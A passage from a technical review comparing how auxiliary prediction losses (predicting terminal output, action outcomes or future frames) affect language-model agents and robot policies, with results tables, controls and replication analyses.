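| Training targets | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 9.2 ± 0.5 | 18.2 ± 0.8 |
| Actions, two passes through the data | 9.3 ± 0.5 | 17.0 ± 0.8 |
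| Actions and observations together (ActObs) | 7.9 ± 0.5 | 16.1 ± 0.8 |
| Observations first, then actions | 8.3 ± 0.5 | 15.9 ± 0.8 |
| Observations | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Actions first, then observations | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Actions and shuffled observations | 3.7 ± 0.7 | 9.0 ± 1.2 |
| Actions and unrelated logs | 7.9 ± 0.9 | 16.9 ± 1.5 |

A model trained only on observations (the terminal's output) couldn't complete any task, and neither could one trained first on actions and then only on observations. Observation prediction can't replace imitation, and ending training with observations alone can make a model lose its ability to act.

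The sequential version, which learns observations first and actions second, resembles the order in *Early Experience*. It had as much observation training as ActObs and ended with a full pass on actions, but this helped little after GRPO. Its pass@1 was 5.3% at 4B and 11.9% at 8B, close to the masked models, and its pass@16 at 8B was the same 23.6%. In another version, Zhang and colleagues trained on both targets for the first 100 of 781 steps and on actions alone after that. After GRPO, its pass@8 was only 19.1%, compared with 23.6% for full ActObs. The benefit with more attempts therefore seems to require observation prediction to continue until fine-tuning ends.

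The shuffled control paired actions with observations from other transcripts. Single-attempt success fell to 3.7%, and the paper concludes that observations help only when they match the actions. However, shuffling the observations also changes the context for later actions. A model may learn from such transcripts that the screen is a poor guide to what to do next, which could hurt performance even without a prediction loss. Consistent with this explanation, the model trained on shuffled observations repeated exactly the same command after 76% of errors, compared with 52% for ActObs.

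In a more informative control, Zhang and colleagues replaced the observations with unrelated logs from other software, matched for length and format. The model trained on these logs did as well as ActObs after fine-tuning, so predicting the real consequences of commands gave no measurable advantage at this stage over predicting unrelated text.

Neither the shuffled version nor the version with unrelated logs went through GRPO, so the experiment doesn't show whether the later gains depend on predicting real consequences. Running GRPO on both would be the most useful comparison to add. If the version with unrelated logs improved as much as ActObs, the gains would have to come from some general effect of the extra loss, such as weaker imitation of the expert, rather than from a world model.

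### Varying the weight on observations

For the 8B model, smaller values of λ did no visible harm after fine-tuning, with a pass@1 of 9.0% at λ = 0.05 and 9.3% at λ = 0.25. At a larger value, λ = 2, pass@1 was 8.1% and pass@4 was 14.6%, compared with a pass@4 of 18.2% with masking.

After GRPO, more weight on observations raised success over eight attempts but not over one:

| λ | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
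|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 ± 0.5 | 21.0 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 11.4 ± 0.7 | 21.3 ± 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 11.0 ± 0.8 | 22.5 ± 1.0 |
| 1 | 11.0 ± 0.5 | 23.6 ± 1.1 |

The steady rise in pass@8 makes it less likely that the difference between λ = 0 and λ = 1 is due to chance, although scores at neighbouring values of λ differ by at most slightly more than one standard error. With only one attempt, the agent did best without observation loss. Zhang and colleagues ran this sweep only at 8B, so a 4B agent, which did better on single attempts with ActObs, might do best with a different weight.

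### What happens to the two gradients

To see how the losses interact, Zhang and colleagues saved copies of the models during fine-tuning and calculated the gradient of each loss on the same 256 held-out transcripts. They measured the angle between the two gradients by its cosine:

cos = (g_obs · g_act) / (‖g_obs‖ ‖g_act‖)

A value of 1 means that both losses push the weights in the same direction, and −1 means that they push them in opposite directions. At 0 the gradients are orthogonal, so a very small gradient step on one loss leaves the other unchanged.

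The cosine between the two losses' gradients started at 0.83 and became indistinguishable from zero within 10 to 20 steps. Early on, both losses probably fall as the model adjusts to the format of terminal transcripts. After that, their gradients no longer point in similar directions. This doesn't mean that the losses conflict, since two unrelated directions in a network with billions of weights are nearly always close to orthogonal. But it helps explain why predicting observations didn't immediately improve imitation, because for almost all of fine-tuning, a step that reduced one loss did little to reduce the other.

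With masking, the observation gradient also grew to about 41 times the size of the action gradient, partly because the action gradient shrinks as the model learns to copy the expert, while nothing in training reduces the observation loss. With ActObs, the observation gradient stayed at about half the size of the action gradient.

A separate test on 300 held-out transcripts measured how well the models predicted terminal output. Masked fine-tuning made these predictions worse than the original model's in most positions, even though its training data included thousands of examples of terminal output as context. ActObs improved the predictions, partly because every reply starts with a fixed header that is easy to memorise, but they also improved for error messages and other output later in the reply.

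This is the measurement of mechanism most relevant to robustness. A model that can predict an error message has information that could help it avoid the error or recover from it. But the held-out transcripts came from the same expert as the training data, so the test doesn't show how well the model predicts what follows its own unusual mistakes. The lamp-and-door example also showed that a network can encode useful information about its environment without using it to choose actions.

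### More varied commands

Zhang and colleagues measured entropy as an indicator of exploration, meaning how widely the agent varies its attempts. Entropy is high when a model spreads probability over many possible next tokens and low when it puts most of it on one. After GRPO, the 8B model's average entropy on its own attempts was 0.779 with ActObs and 0.716 with masking. Entropy was also higher with ActObs when both models were given the same 200 transcripts (0.755 against 0.719), so the gap doesn't arise only because the models reach different situations.

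Both models' predictions were about equally certain for the first few tokens of a command, which usually name the program to run. ActObs's predictions were less certain later in the command, where the arguments, file paths and optional settings tend to appear.

How often an agent tries an unusual setting can make a large difference over many attempts. If a task needs a setting that the agent picks 2% of the time, 16 independent attempts have a 28% chance of including it at least once. If the agent picks it 0.1% of the time, the chance is 1.6%. GRPO can reinforce the successful choice only if it appears in at least one attempt during training.

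Adding randomness alone did not improve the masked model much. When Zhang and colleagues raised its sampling temperature until its entropy matched that of ActObs, no pass@k score changed by more than 0.7 points and the model solved no additional tasks. After reinforcement learning, ActObs also remained closer to its initial behaviour than the masked model did. The researchers argue that ActObs therefore kept more of the useful alternatives it had at the start.

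ActObs raised entropy after fine-tuning and the unrelated-log control didn't, which offers some support for linking the increase to real terminal output. However, shuffled observations raised entropy about as much as ActObs, so the increase doesn't require a correct model of what each command does.

In one task, the agent had to start a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside the real one, and make its login prompt available. The default memory of 128 megabytes was too little to start the machine. Only an ActObs agent solved the task. It tried a dozen different launch commands, including several memory sizes, before it launched the machine with 1,024 megabytes. The log stayed empty throughout, so no error message pointed to memory. The agent seems to have found the answer by trying alternatives rather than by foreseeing what more memory would do.

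### Recovering from errors

Zhang and colleagues didn't corrupt the terminal output or replace the agents' commands, so none of their results directly measures robustness to perturbed inputs or actions. The closest evidence is how the agents behaved after making their own errors.

In one task, the agent had to recover lost changes to a website with the version-control program Git and merge them into the main branch. The agents found the changes easily but had trouble merging them. A successful ActObs agent tried two ways of applying the changes, got error messages from both, then restored the content by hand and saved it. The masked model got as far as merging in two attempts, but lost its progress because of a display program that had taken over the terminal and a faulty rewrite of a file. Consequence prediction should encourage the kind of recovery the ActObs agent made, but we can't tell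 from a single task whether the training loss caused it.

Averaged over all attempts, the methods differ little. Before reinforcement learning, the 8B model ran into 26.8 errors per attempt with ActObs and 23.7 with masking, and it repeated the failed command after 52% and 56% of those errors, respectively. Reinforcement learning with GRPO reduced the errors to 10.9 per attempt with ActObs and 12.4 with masking, and it cut repetition to less than 1% of errors with both methods.

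## Language-model agents that predict the results of their own actions

ActObs learns only from what happened after an expert's commands. A competent expert seldom mistypes a file name or calls a function that doesn't exist, so its transcripts contain few of the error messages that a weaker agent will see. Developers can fill this gap by letting the agent act during training and recording what the environment returns. The recordings then include the results of bad choices, as the exploratory steps did in the lamp-and-door example. However, an agent that usually acts badly also collects many replies from which it learns very little.

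### Branching from the expert's path

In *Early Experience*, Zhang and colleagues use expert demonstrations as starting points for exploration. Their main method works as follows:

1. Take a state s_i from a demonstration, where the expert took action a_i.
2. Have the language model propose K other actions for that state.
3. Carry out each one from s_i and record the state that follows.
4. Train the model to predict these outcomes, along with the outcomes of the expert's own actions.
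5. Fine-tune the same weights on the expert's actions by ordinary cloning.

For the alternative actions, the loss in step 4 is

L_outcome = −Σ_i Σ_j log p_θ(s_i^j | s_i, a_i^j)

where a_i^j is the j-th alternative action in state s_i, and s_i^j is the state it leads to. In one customer-service example, the model calls a function named find_user_id_by_name_and_zip. The real name has no "and", so the environment replies that the action is unknown. A clone sees only the correct name, while a model that learns to predict this reply has to encode something about which names are valid.

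Each branch is only one step long, and nobody labels the right action in the state it reaches. The method can therefore teach an agent what a mistake leads to but, unlike DAgger, it doesn't show the agent how to recover.

Some of the alternative actions are chosen at random rather than proposed by the model. In ALFWorld, a text version of household chores, Zhang and colleagues drew eight permitted actions at random. Many did nothing, such as examining a desk that the agent was already looking at. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they mixed the model's proposals with random actions. They also had the model predict short summaries of web pages instead of the raw pages, and used summaries of retrieved documents in a search task, where predicting the full text had worked less well.

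### Gains over cloning

Zhang and colleagues tested three open models, with about 3, 7 and 8 billion weights, in eight environments. The table gives success rates in per cent, first for cloning alone, then for outcome prediction followed by cloning. For SearchQA, the figures are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

| Environment | 3B | 7B | 8B |
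|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 78.1 → 83.6 | 78.1 → 82.8 | 80.5 → 85.9 |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory tasks) | 51.6 → 55.5 | 53.9 → 59.4 | 54.7 → 57.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 19.4 → 28.3 | 16.7 → 22.2 | 17.2 → 25.0 |
| BFCLv3 (function calls) | 21.3 → 25.3 | 26.7 → 29.3 | 16.0 → 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 24.3 → 26.1 | 33.9 → 38.7 | 35.9 → 40.8 |
| SearchQA (questions needing several searches) | 38.0 → 39.0 | 39.9 → 40.8 | 41.0 → 44.3 |
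| WebShop (online shopping) | 41.8 → 60.2 | 51.6 → 56.2 | 47.3 → 58.6 |
| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 6.1 → 8.5 | 4.2 → 7.3 | 4.9 → 8.5 |

Scores rose in all 24 comparisons, by 5 points on average, but most of the individual gains are small compared with the noise. The ALFWorld scores are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 test tasks, so the gains there are six or seven tasks, or about one standard error. The BFCLv3 scores are consistent with 75 tasks, so the gains there are two or three tasks. Chance alone is still very unlikely to produce gains in all 24 comparisons, even though they are not fully independent, because the three models share the same tests and demonstrations.

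The amount of training is harder to compare. Zhang and colleagues say both methods use the same total number of updates. But in ALFWorld, at the reported batch size of 16, one pass through the 189,279 outcome examples takes about 11,800 updates, while two passes through the 21,031 expert actions take about 2,600. The reported total may count only the updates on expert actions, in which case the model with outcome prediction received many more updates overall.

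The method also needed fewer demonstrations than cloning. It beat cloning on the full set with an eighth of the demonstrations in WebShop and half in ALFWorld. Increasing K steadily improved the 8B model. The advantage persisted after further training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. In WebShop, the 8B model reached 91.4% when GRPO followed outcome prediction and 80.5% when it followed cloning alone.

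### Unfamiliar tasks and missing functions

Three of the environments also have out-of-domain tests. On ALFWorld's test, outcome prediction raised success from 74.2% to 77.3% for the 3B model, from 64.1% to 70.3% for the 7B model and from 63.3% to 78.1% for the 8B model. The 8B model's gain is more than two standard errors. Out-of-domain success divided by success on familiar tasks, a measure like retention, rose from 79% to 91% for the 8B model and from 82% to 85% for the 7B model, but fell from 95% to 92% for the 3B model. So the two larger models became less sensitive to the change of tasks as well as better overall.

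Out-of-domain gains in SearchQA were 2.2 to 4.9 points. BFCLv3's harder versions withhold a function the agent needs, leave out a detail from the user's request, or add a lot of irrelevant data. Average success across these versions rose by 0.9 to 5.3 points.

The missing-function test comes closest to a perturbation, because the agent has to notice that its usual tools can't do the job. Success on its 75 tasks rose from 0% to 1.3%, from 5.3% to 10.7% and from 1.3% to 4.0% for the three models, or by one, four and two tasks. Even the best model failed about nine times in ten. The results concern new tasks and changed tools rather than recovery from a disturbance, because Zhang and colleagues didn't corrupt the environment's replies or replace the agents' actions.

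### Extra data or an extra loss

Compared with a clone, a model trained this way has an extra loss and extra data. In ALFWorld, the extra data is the results of 168,248 actions that the expert didn't take. We can't tell whether the loss or the data helps by comparing the model with one trained only by cloning.

ActObs, which added the prediction loss without extra data, didn't improve single-attempt success on terminal tasks after fine-tuning. This suggests that the alternative actions in Early Experience matter, but the two methods were tested in different environments. The missing comparison is a version of Early Experience with no alternative actions (K = 0), which would learn to predict only the outcomes of the expert's actions before cloning them.

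Zhang and colleagues also tested another way to use the alternative actions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to prefer one response over another, here the expert's action over an alternative, and ignores the outcomes. With the 8B model, DPO reached 53.1% in WebShop and 82.8% in ALFWorld, improving on cloning by about half as much as outcome prediction did. These figures come from the best checkpoint before training collapsed, which happened within tens of steps. A more stable version might have come closer to outcome prediction.

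Their second method, self-reflection, uses the outcomes without training the model to predict them. The model sees the outcomes of the expert's action and of the alternatives, then explains why the expert's choice was better. For example, it might write that a red shirt costs more than the shopper's budget. Training then teaches the model to produce the explanation and the expert's action from the state alone.

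Self-reflection raised scores by 6.5 points on average, more than outcome prediction did. For the 8B model in WebShop and ALFWorld, the two methods were within a point. Explanations written without knowledge of the outcomes made the 8B model worse than plain cloning in both environments, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain. Information about the results of alternative actions seems useful, but a prediction loss is only one way to get it into the policy.

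### Attempts to reproduce the gains

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) includes a replication with the same 7B model in ALFWorld. The table shows success rates in per cent, with the spread over three runs where available.

| | Cloning | With outcome prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original, familiar tasks | 78.1 | 82.8 |
| Original, out-of-domain tasks | 64.1 | 70.3 |
| Replication, familiar tasks | 84.9 ± 1.9 | 85.6 ± 1.6 |
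| Replication, out-of-domain tasks | 77.6 ± 3.2 | 78.1 ± 1.6 |

The gain almost disappears because the replication's clone is much stronger than the original clone, by 7 points on familiar tasks and more than 13 on the others. It even beats the original model with outcome prediction. On τ²-Bench, a newer set of customer-service tasks, cloning scored 43.7% overall and outcome prediction 43.3%. Outcome prediction lowered success on retail tasks from 48.3% to 40.8% but raised it on airline tasks from 38.3% to 46.7%.

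The replication trained on the outcome data and the expert actions together, whereas the original trained on the outcomes first. Training on the expert actions last may matter, because it could restore any ability to act that the model lost while learning to predict. The replication therefore doesn't refute the two-stage method, but it shows that a gain over a weak clone may not carry over to a well-trained one.

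Self-reflection scored higher than cloning on unfamiliar tasks, with 82.3% against 77.6% in the replication's out-of-domain test. But GPT-4o, a larger model, wrote the explanations here because the 7B model couldn't reliably write coherent ones.

In *Counterfactual Distillation*, Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) included a baseline that trained models to predict outcomes before applying GRPO, without expert demonstrations. Across four environments and two models, this baseline had a higher single-attempt success rate than GRPO alone in three comparisons and a lower one in five. Its average was 53.3%, compared with 54.3% for GRPO alone. Both models did better with outcome prediction in ALFWorld. The largest drop was in WebShop, where the 7B model's success rate was 61.6% with outcome prediction and 67.5% without it.

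Their own method turns outcomes into new action labels. After a failure, the agent picks the step where it thinks it went wrong and writes a short lesson. The software restores the environment to that step, and the agent tries again with the lesson in view. The model is then trained to choose the revised action from the original history, without the lesson. Unlike the one-step branches in Early Experience, this method teaches the policy what to do in situations it reached through its own behaviour.

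Ge and colleagues' method mostly improved success over many attempts. With 128 attempts per task, it was the best in all eight comparisons. With one attempt, its success rate averaged 54.9%, barely above GRPO alone. Ge and colleagues also tested self-reflection with expert demonstrations in ScienceWorld, where it raised single-attempt success from 37.3% to 40.9%, an increase close to the original gain for the same model.

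### The same loss inside reinforcement learning

Other researchers apply the prediction loss while the agent learns from task rewards. Their results can show whether learning to predict outcomes changes how a language model acts, but not whether the loss improves cloning, because the agent has no expert actions to imitate at this stage.

*ECHO*, from Microsoft Research, adds terminal-output prediction to GRPO:

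L = L_GRPO + λ·L_env

L_env = −(1/|O|) Σ_{t∈O′} log p_θ(x_t | x_{<t})

Here x_t is a token in the transcript and O is the set of all observation tokens. O′ leaves out the standard warnings about badly formatted commands because the model memorised them within about 60 training steps. The transcripts come from the current version of the agent, so the prediction targets change as its behaviour changes.

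Prediction is most useful when every attempt fails. If an agent has a 5% chance of solving a task, all 16 attempts in a GRPO group fail 44% of the time, and their rewards then provide no training signal. The agent can still learn from those attempts because L_env trains it to predict the terminal's replies.

The table shows single-attempt success in per cent on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five attempts at each.

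| Starting model | Before | After GRPO | After GRPO with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.27 | 5.17 | 10.79 |
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on expert transcripts | 5.62 | 7.64 | 7.87 |

With prediction, the 8B model's successes nearly doubled, from 12 to 23 out of 445 attempts, but that gain is just under two standard errors if the attempts were independent. The 14B model's gain, from 23 successes to 48, is about three standard errors. For a model fine-tuned on about 15,000 expert demonstrations, prediction added only one success, but it raised that model's success rate from 63.5% to 73.1% on 100 held-out tasks resembling those in training.

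On the same 100 tasks, the 8B model trained with prediction but no demonstrations reached 63.7%, about the same as the expert-tuned model after GRPO alone. The researchers suggest that demonstrations partly teach a model how a terminal responds, and that it can learn this from its own attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, prediction closed only half the gap to the expert-tuned model. They think demonstrations there also teach strategy, such as which command to try first and when to stop.

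### Does better prediction lead to better actions?

*ECHO* tested whether the agents had learned how terminals behave by measuring how well they predicted the results of commands issued by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. On the 100 held-out tasks, training with L_env reduced the 8B model's average loss per token from 0.29 to 0.07. On two less familiar sets of tasks, the loss fell from 0.46 to 0.32 and from 0.35 to 0.25. The training therefore also improved predictions about commands the agent hadn't issued itself.

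GRPO alone barely changed these losses but raised the 8B model's success on the held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%. An agent can evidently get much better at a task without getting better at predicting terminal output. Adding prediction raised success by another 8.8 points, a useful gain but less than half of that from GRPO alone.

The researchers then switched off the reward and trained their best 8B agent for up to 100 more steps on prediction alone. Its success rate rose by 3.8 points on the held-out tasks, by 10 points (from about 11%) on tasks that involved writing Python scripts, and by 5.2 points on another unfamiliar set. It fell by 3.9 points on a fourth set. For the unfamiliar tasks, the researchers trained it only on attempts in which every tool call was valid, because it could otherwise learn mainly from malformed commands and unproductive loops.

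This is the most direct evidence that predicting consequences can improve a language model's choice of actions, since no reward or expert indicated which actions were good. The reported figures are the best changes reached during the extra training, so they probably overstate the typical effect. The agent was also competent before the extra training and had already trained with the prediction loss. In ActObs, by contrast, models whose fine-tuning ended with expert observations alone could no longer complete any terminal task.

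### How much weight prediction can bear

*ECHO* tested seven weights for its prediction loss between 0.001 and 0.2. The useful range was 0.01 to 0.05. Smaller weights were too weak to reliably improve prediction. At 0.1, the agent's performance stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 training could collapse into repetitive behaviour that produced terminal output that was easy to predict but useless for the task.

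This kind of collapse can't happen when a model learns from a fixed set of expert transcripts, because its behaviour doesn't affect the training data. It can happen when an agent trains on data it generates itself. The loss doesn't explicitly reward the agent for choosing commands with predictable results, but the same weights are used to choose commands and predict their results, so learning to predict can change which commands it chooses. If it chooses duller commands, the data it generates for further training will be duller too.

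Prime Intellect's *True Agents Model the World* (2026) reports early results from the same approach on two larger sets of runs. In one, agents wrote programs in Forth, a little-used programming language, and could submit code, run it and search the documentation. In the other, they answered questions by searching the web.

A loss weight of 0.05 made GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, get worse on the Forth tests after about 50 steps. With a loss weight of 0.005, it mostly outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning until about step 500, when its scores suddenly fell. By then it had seen each of the 419 training problems almost ten times. Prime Intellect suspects overfitting but can't rule out a random crash.

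The much smaller Qwen3-4B remained stable for 500 steps with weights of 0.05 and 1.0. On Forth problems harder than those in training, it did better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The GLM runs also used a different optimiser, so their greater sensitivity to the weight may not be due to model size. In a longer run with a weight of 0.5, the 4B model collapsed after about 600 steps when it predicted the output of every tool. It remained stable for 1,000 steps when it predicted only the results of submitting and running code.

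Training agents to predict web search results led to overfitting sooner. It improved performance on new questions at first, but performance crashed shortly before step 600, after about one pass through the training questions. An agent can predict a program's output by learning the rules of the programming language, whereas predicting a search result often requires memorising a particular page. Prime Intellect concludes that data requiring such memorisation is suitable for one pass at most.

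The effect on other tasks was inconsistent. Training on Forth with prediction made the 4B model better at Wordle. On a set of varied tool-use tasks, prediction hurt when the agent had up to 200 turns per Forth problem and helped when it had 10. Some of the transfer had little to do with understanding consequences. In the 500-step runs, agents that predicted outcomes also searched the Forth documentation more often, which helped them in web search, where making many searches solves most questions. Training on prediction without reward made agents worse at their tasks, unlike in most of the reward-free tests in *ECHO*.

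### Predicting only what matters for the next decision

Search results and web pages contain a lot of text that is irrelevant to what the agent should do. *Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether excluding this text from the prediction target would make the loss more reliable.

They split each observation into sentences or blocks of a web page. For each piece, they calculated how probable the agent's actual next response would be if the agent had seen only that piece. They kept the pieces that gave the response an average log-probability more than half a standard deviation above the mean. Suppose five sentences score −1.0, −1.2, −1.1, −0.4 and −1.3. The mean is −1.0 and the standard deviation about 0.32, so the threshold is −0.84 and only the fourth sentence remains as a target. The agent still reads the full observation when it acts.

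They also gave less weight to targets that the model already predicts well. If the model gives the target's tokens a typical probability of 0.8, the weight is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The table shows the results with GRPO as percentages.

| Model and task | GRPO | Predicting everything | Predicting selected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, single-step questions | 44.6 | 44.3 | 45.8 |
| 1.7B, multi-step questions | 18.9 | 17.7 | 22.1 |
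| 1.7B, WebShop | 37.8 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| 8B, single-step questions | 45.9 | 48.8 | 50.1 |
| 8B, multi-step questions | 35.8 | 38.2 | 40.5 |
| 8B, WebShop | 43.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |

Ran and colleagues describe full-observation prediction as unstable because it sometimes did worse than GRPO alone. The largest drop, 1.2 points on multi-step questions, comes mostly from one small test. The agent answered five fewer of its 125 questions correctly, and the test counts for a quarter of the average. Without it, the drop is about 0.2 points.

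In 12 further comparisons with other models and reinforcement learning algorithms, predicting everything helped in seven and hurt in five, each involving a model with 1.5 billion weights. With models of 3 billion weights or more, predicting everything improved average accuracy in every question-answering comparison. Very small models may lack the capacity to learn to predict whole documents without getting worse at answering questions. Predicting selected parts did better than GRPO alone in all 12 comparisons.

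More than half of the 1.7B model's improvement in accuracy on multi-step questions, from 17.7% to 22.1%, didn't depend on selection. The model reached 20.3% when it predicted everything but gave less weight to text it already predicted well. The selection method keeps whatever best supports the agent's next response, even when that response is wrong. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures correlation and can't identify which information causes a good decision.

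### Rewarding the right meaning instead of the exact words

A token-level loss penalises a model for describing an outcome correctly if its wording differs from the recorded next state. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* proposes RWML, which compares meanings instead. The model reasons about an action and writes a description of the next state. A separate embedding model turns this description and the real next state into vectors. The model receives a reward of 1 if the cosine distance between the vectors is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then trains the model to increase this reward.

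The training data come from the model's own attempts, with no expert actions or task rewards. The table shows average success rates, in per cent, before and after an additional stage of reinforcement learning on the tasks themselves. The ALFWorld model has 7 billion parameters and the τ²-Bench model has 8 billion.

| Preparation | ALFWorld | ALFWorld after task training | τ²-Bench | τ²-Bench after task training |
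|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 81.0 | 31.9 | 38.0 |
| Token-level prediction | 2.8 | 80.4 | 27.9 | 40.3 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 87.9 | 38.8 | 43.7 |

The paper also includes a control that separates the effect of the extra loss from that of the extra data. It used the same data and training budget but rewarded the model only for using the correct output format. Success was 15.1% in ALFWorld and 32.2% on τ²-Bench, hardly better than without training. Nearly all of RWML's immediate gain therefore comes from learning to predict the right outcome. Early Experience has no such control.

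The comparison with token-level prediction is less clear because RWML lets the model reason before it predicts, while the token-level version trained the model to predict with its reasoning left empty. The token-level model may have fallen to 2.8% in ALFWorld partly because it had learned not to reason before acting. Task training brought it back to 80.4%, so most of the drop was reversible.

On τ²-Bench, RWML also reduced the share of invalid tool calls, such as those with invented function names or wrong arguments, from 24.9% to 8.8%. In ALFWorld, after task training, the agent succeeded on 90.1% of unfamiliar tasks with RWML and 79.2% without it. Neither test involved an outside disturbance, but an agent that makes fewer invalid calls has fewer errors to recover from.

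The method depends on the quality of the agent's attempts. In ALFWorld, 43.2% of the 7B model's actions were invalid, and RWML worked only after the researchers filtered out most of the easy-to-predict examples. Without this filter, success fell to 2.9%. With scripted attempts that had no invalid actions, omitting the filter no longer caused a large drop.

Comparing embeddings can also miss important details. If a tool's reply contains a customer number and the prediction leaves it out, the two embeddings may still be very close. The researchers therefore measured word overlap instead for tool replies on τ²-Bench. Using embeddings for everything reduced the success rate before task training from 38.8% to 34.7%.

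## Robot policies with and without a future-prediction loss

The language-model agents in these experiments faced unfamiliar tasks and missing tools, but researchers rarely disturbed them on purpose. This is easier to do with simulated robots, because researchers can move a camera or blur an image without changing anything else. Several groups have used such disturbances to compare robot policies trained with and without a future-prediction loss.

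### LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a bowl and putting it on a plate. It has four suites of ten tasks each. In Spatial, the robot must tell identical objects apart by their position. Object varies the objects, Goal varies the goal but keeps the scene fixed, and Long requires several steps in sequence. Many recent policies complete more than 95% of the tasks, so an added loss can raise nominal success only slightly.

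Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, built a harder test from the same tasks. A policy trains on the original demonstrations and then attempts 10,030 altered tasks, which fall into seven categories:

- Camera: the fixed camera moves further away, circles the scene or tilts, while the camera on the robot's wrist stays as it was.
- Robot: the arm starts with different joint angles.
- Language: a language model rewrites the instruction, for example by adding irrelevant remarks or calling a plate a flat surface for holding food.
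- Light: the colour, direction, highlights or shadows change.
- Background: the walls, table or floor get new textures.
- Noise: blur or fog degrades the images.
- Layout: extra objects appear, or the target object moves.

Fei and colleagues started with 14,000 altered tasks and dropped those that all or most existing models could solve. Success rates on LIBERO-Plus, and any retention figures based on them, are therefore lower than they would be for randomly chosen alterations.

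Scores in the language category are hard to interpret because a policy can do well on reworded instructions by ignoring them. Fei and colleagues gave the robot policy OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success in the Object suite hardly changed. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the policy still tended to go for the original object.

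LIBERO-Plus also doesn't replace the robot's actions or knock anything over partway through a task. Its robot category comes closest to testing recovery, since it starts the arm in a position where no demonstration started.

### Four ways to add a prediction

Ma and colleagues compared four designs with the same backbone, demonstrations and training schedule. The backbone is Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with about 2 billion weights. An action expert, a second network that reads the backbone's features, produces eight movement commands at a time by flow matching. A frozen encoder turns the frames 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps ahead into target features z, and the policy's prediction of them is ẑ. The total loss is

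L = L_action + 0.1 · (1 − cos(ẑ, z))

The second term is zero when the predicted and real features point in the same direction. The designs differ in where they compute ẑ and in what the action expert can read:

- Implicit Future Alignment attaches a small network to the backbone's visual features in a middle layer. The network predicts the future features patch by patch, and the designers discard it after training.
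- Explicit Future Query adds 16 learned tokens to the backbone's input. Training makes these tokens carry information about the future, and the action expert reads them in use.
- MoT Future Expert runs a second 28-layer transformer beside the backbone. The action expert reads its internal features at every layer.
- External World Predictor uses a separate 12-layer transformer and gives its finished prediction to the action expert.

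Only Implicit Future Alignment is a pure auxiliary loss. It made training about 5% longer, but the deployed policy still took 103 milliseconds per step, the same as the plain policy. The future expert raised this to 136 milliseconds.

Like FutureNav's action-free head, these predictors don't take the robot's action as input, so they learn only what usually comes next in a demonstration.

### What the discarded predictor adds

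The target encoder in the main comparison was DINOv3, which captures what objects are and where their boundaries lie. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Test | Episodes | Actions only | With alignment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 2,000 | 96.7 | 98.6 | +1.9 |
| LIBERO-Plus, overall | 10,030 | 71.8 | 74.1 | +2.3 |
| Camera | 1,599 | 48.2 | 58.0 | +9.8 |
| Robot | 1,550 | 51.4 | 49.7 | −1.7 |
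| Language | 1,537 | 91.4 | 89.5 | −1.9 |
| Light | 1,142 | 96.0 | 94.6 | −1.4 |
| Background | 1,076 | 92.9 | 93.5 | +0.6 |
| Noise | 1,601 | 65.3 | 71.8 | +6.5 |
| Layout | 1,525 | 71.3 | 73.9 | +2.6 |

The overall success rate is total successes divided by total episodes, so each category counts in proportion to its number of episodes. Noise, for example, counts about one and a half times as much as background. A plain average of the seven categories would give 73.8% and 75.9%, a gain of 2.1 points instead of 2.3.

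The camera and noise categories account for the entire overall gain. Together they add 2.6 points, and the other five categories combined subtract about 0.3. If we treat the episodes as independent, the camera gain is more than five standard errors, the noise gain is about four, and the three losses are each under two. Still, when Ma and colleagues tried alignment with six target encoders, success on reworded instructions fell with every one, by 0.4 to 4.6 points. All six comparisons share one baseline run, so a baseline that scored high by chance could produce the same pattern.

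The overall gain held across training runs. Three plain policies with different random seeds scored between 71.1% and 71.8%, and three with alignment scored between 73.7% and 74.8%.

Average retention barely changed, from 74% to 75%, because alignment also improved nominal success. Retention rose from 50% to 59% in the camera category but fell from 53% to 50% in the robot category, which tests unfamiliar starting poses. A policy that had learned how the scene responds to the arm would probably handle those poses better, so alignment seems to have improved the policy's vision more than its grasp of consequences.

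Training the backbone to match DINOv3's features might also improve vision simply because DINOv3 is a strong image encoder, even if the target were the current frame. Ma and colleagues tested this for the future expert on LIBERO-Plus. It scored 73.6% with no prediction loss, 74.0% when it had to match the current frame and 76.2% when it had to predict the future. So about half of its 4.4-point gain over the plain policy came from predicting the future rather than matching the current frame. They don't report the same control for alignment, whose 2.3-point gain could come largely from imitating DINOv3.

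More varied training data can have a much larger effect than a prediction loss. Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO demonstrations in scenes with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds and noise, kept the runs that succeeded, and fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 of them. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and overall success from 67.9% to 79.5%. The designers had to know what kinds of change the test would contain, which a prediction loss doesn't require. Still, this result is the relevant baseline for a prediction loss meant to help a policy handle a moved camera.

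### Pixels, objects, geometry or motion

Ma and colleagues repeated the LIBERO-Plus test with six target encoders. The plain policy scored 71.8%.

| What the target features capture | Alignment | Future queries | Future expert | External predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels of single images (ImageVAE) | 73.8 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
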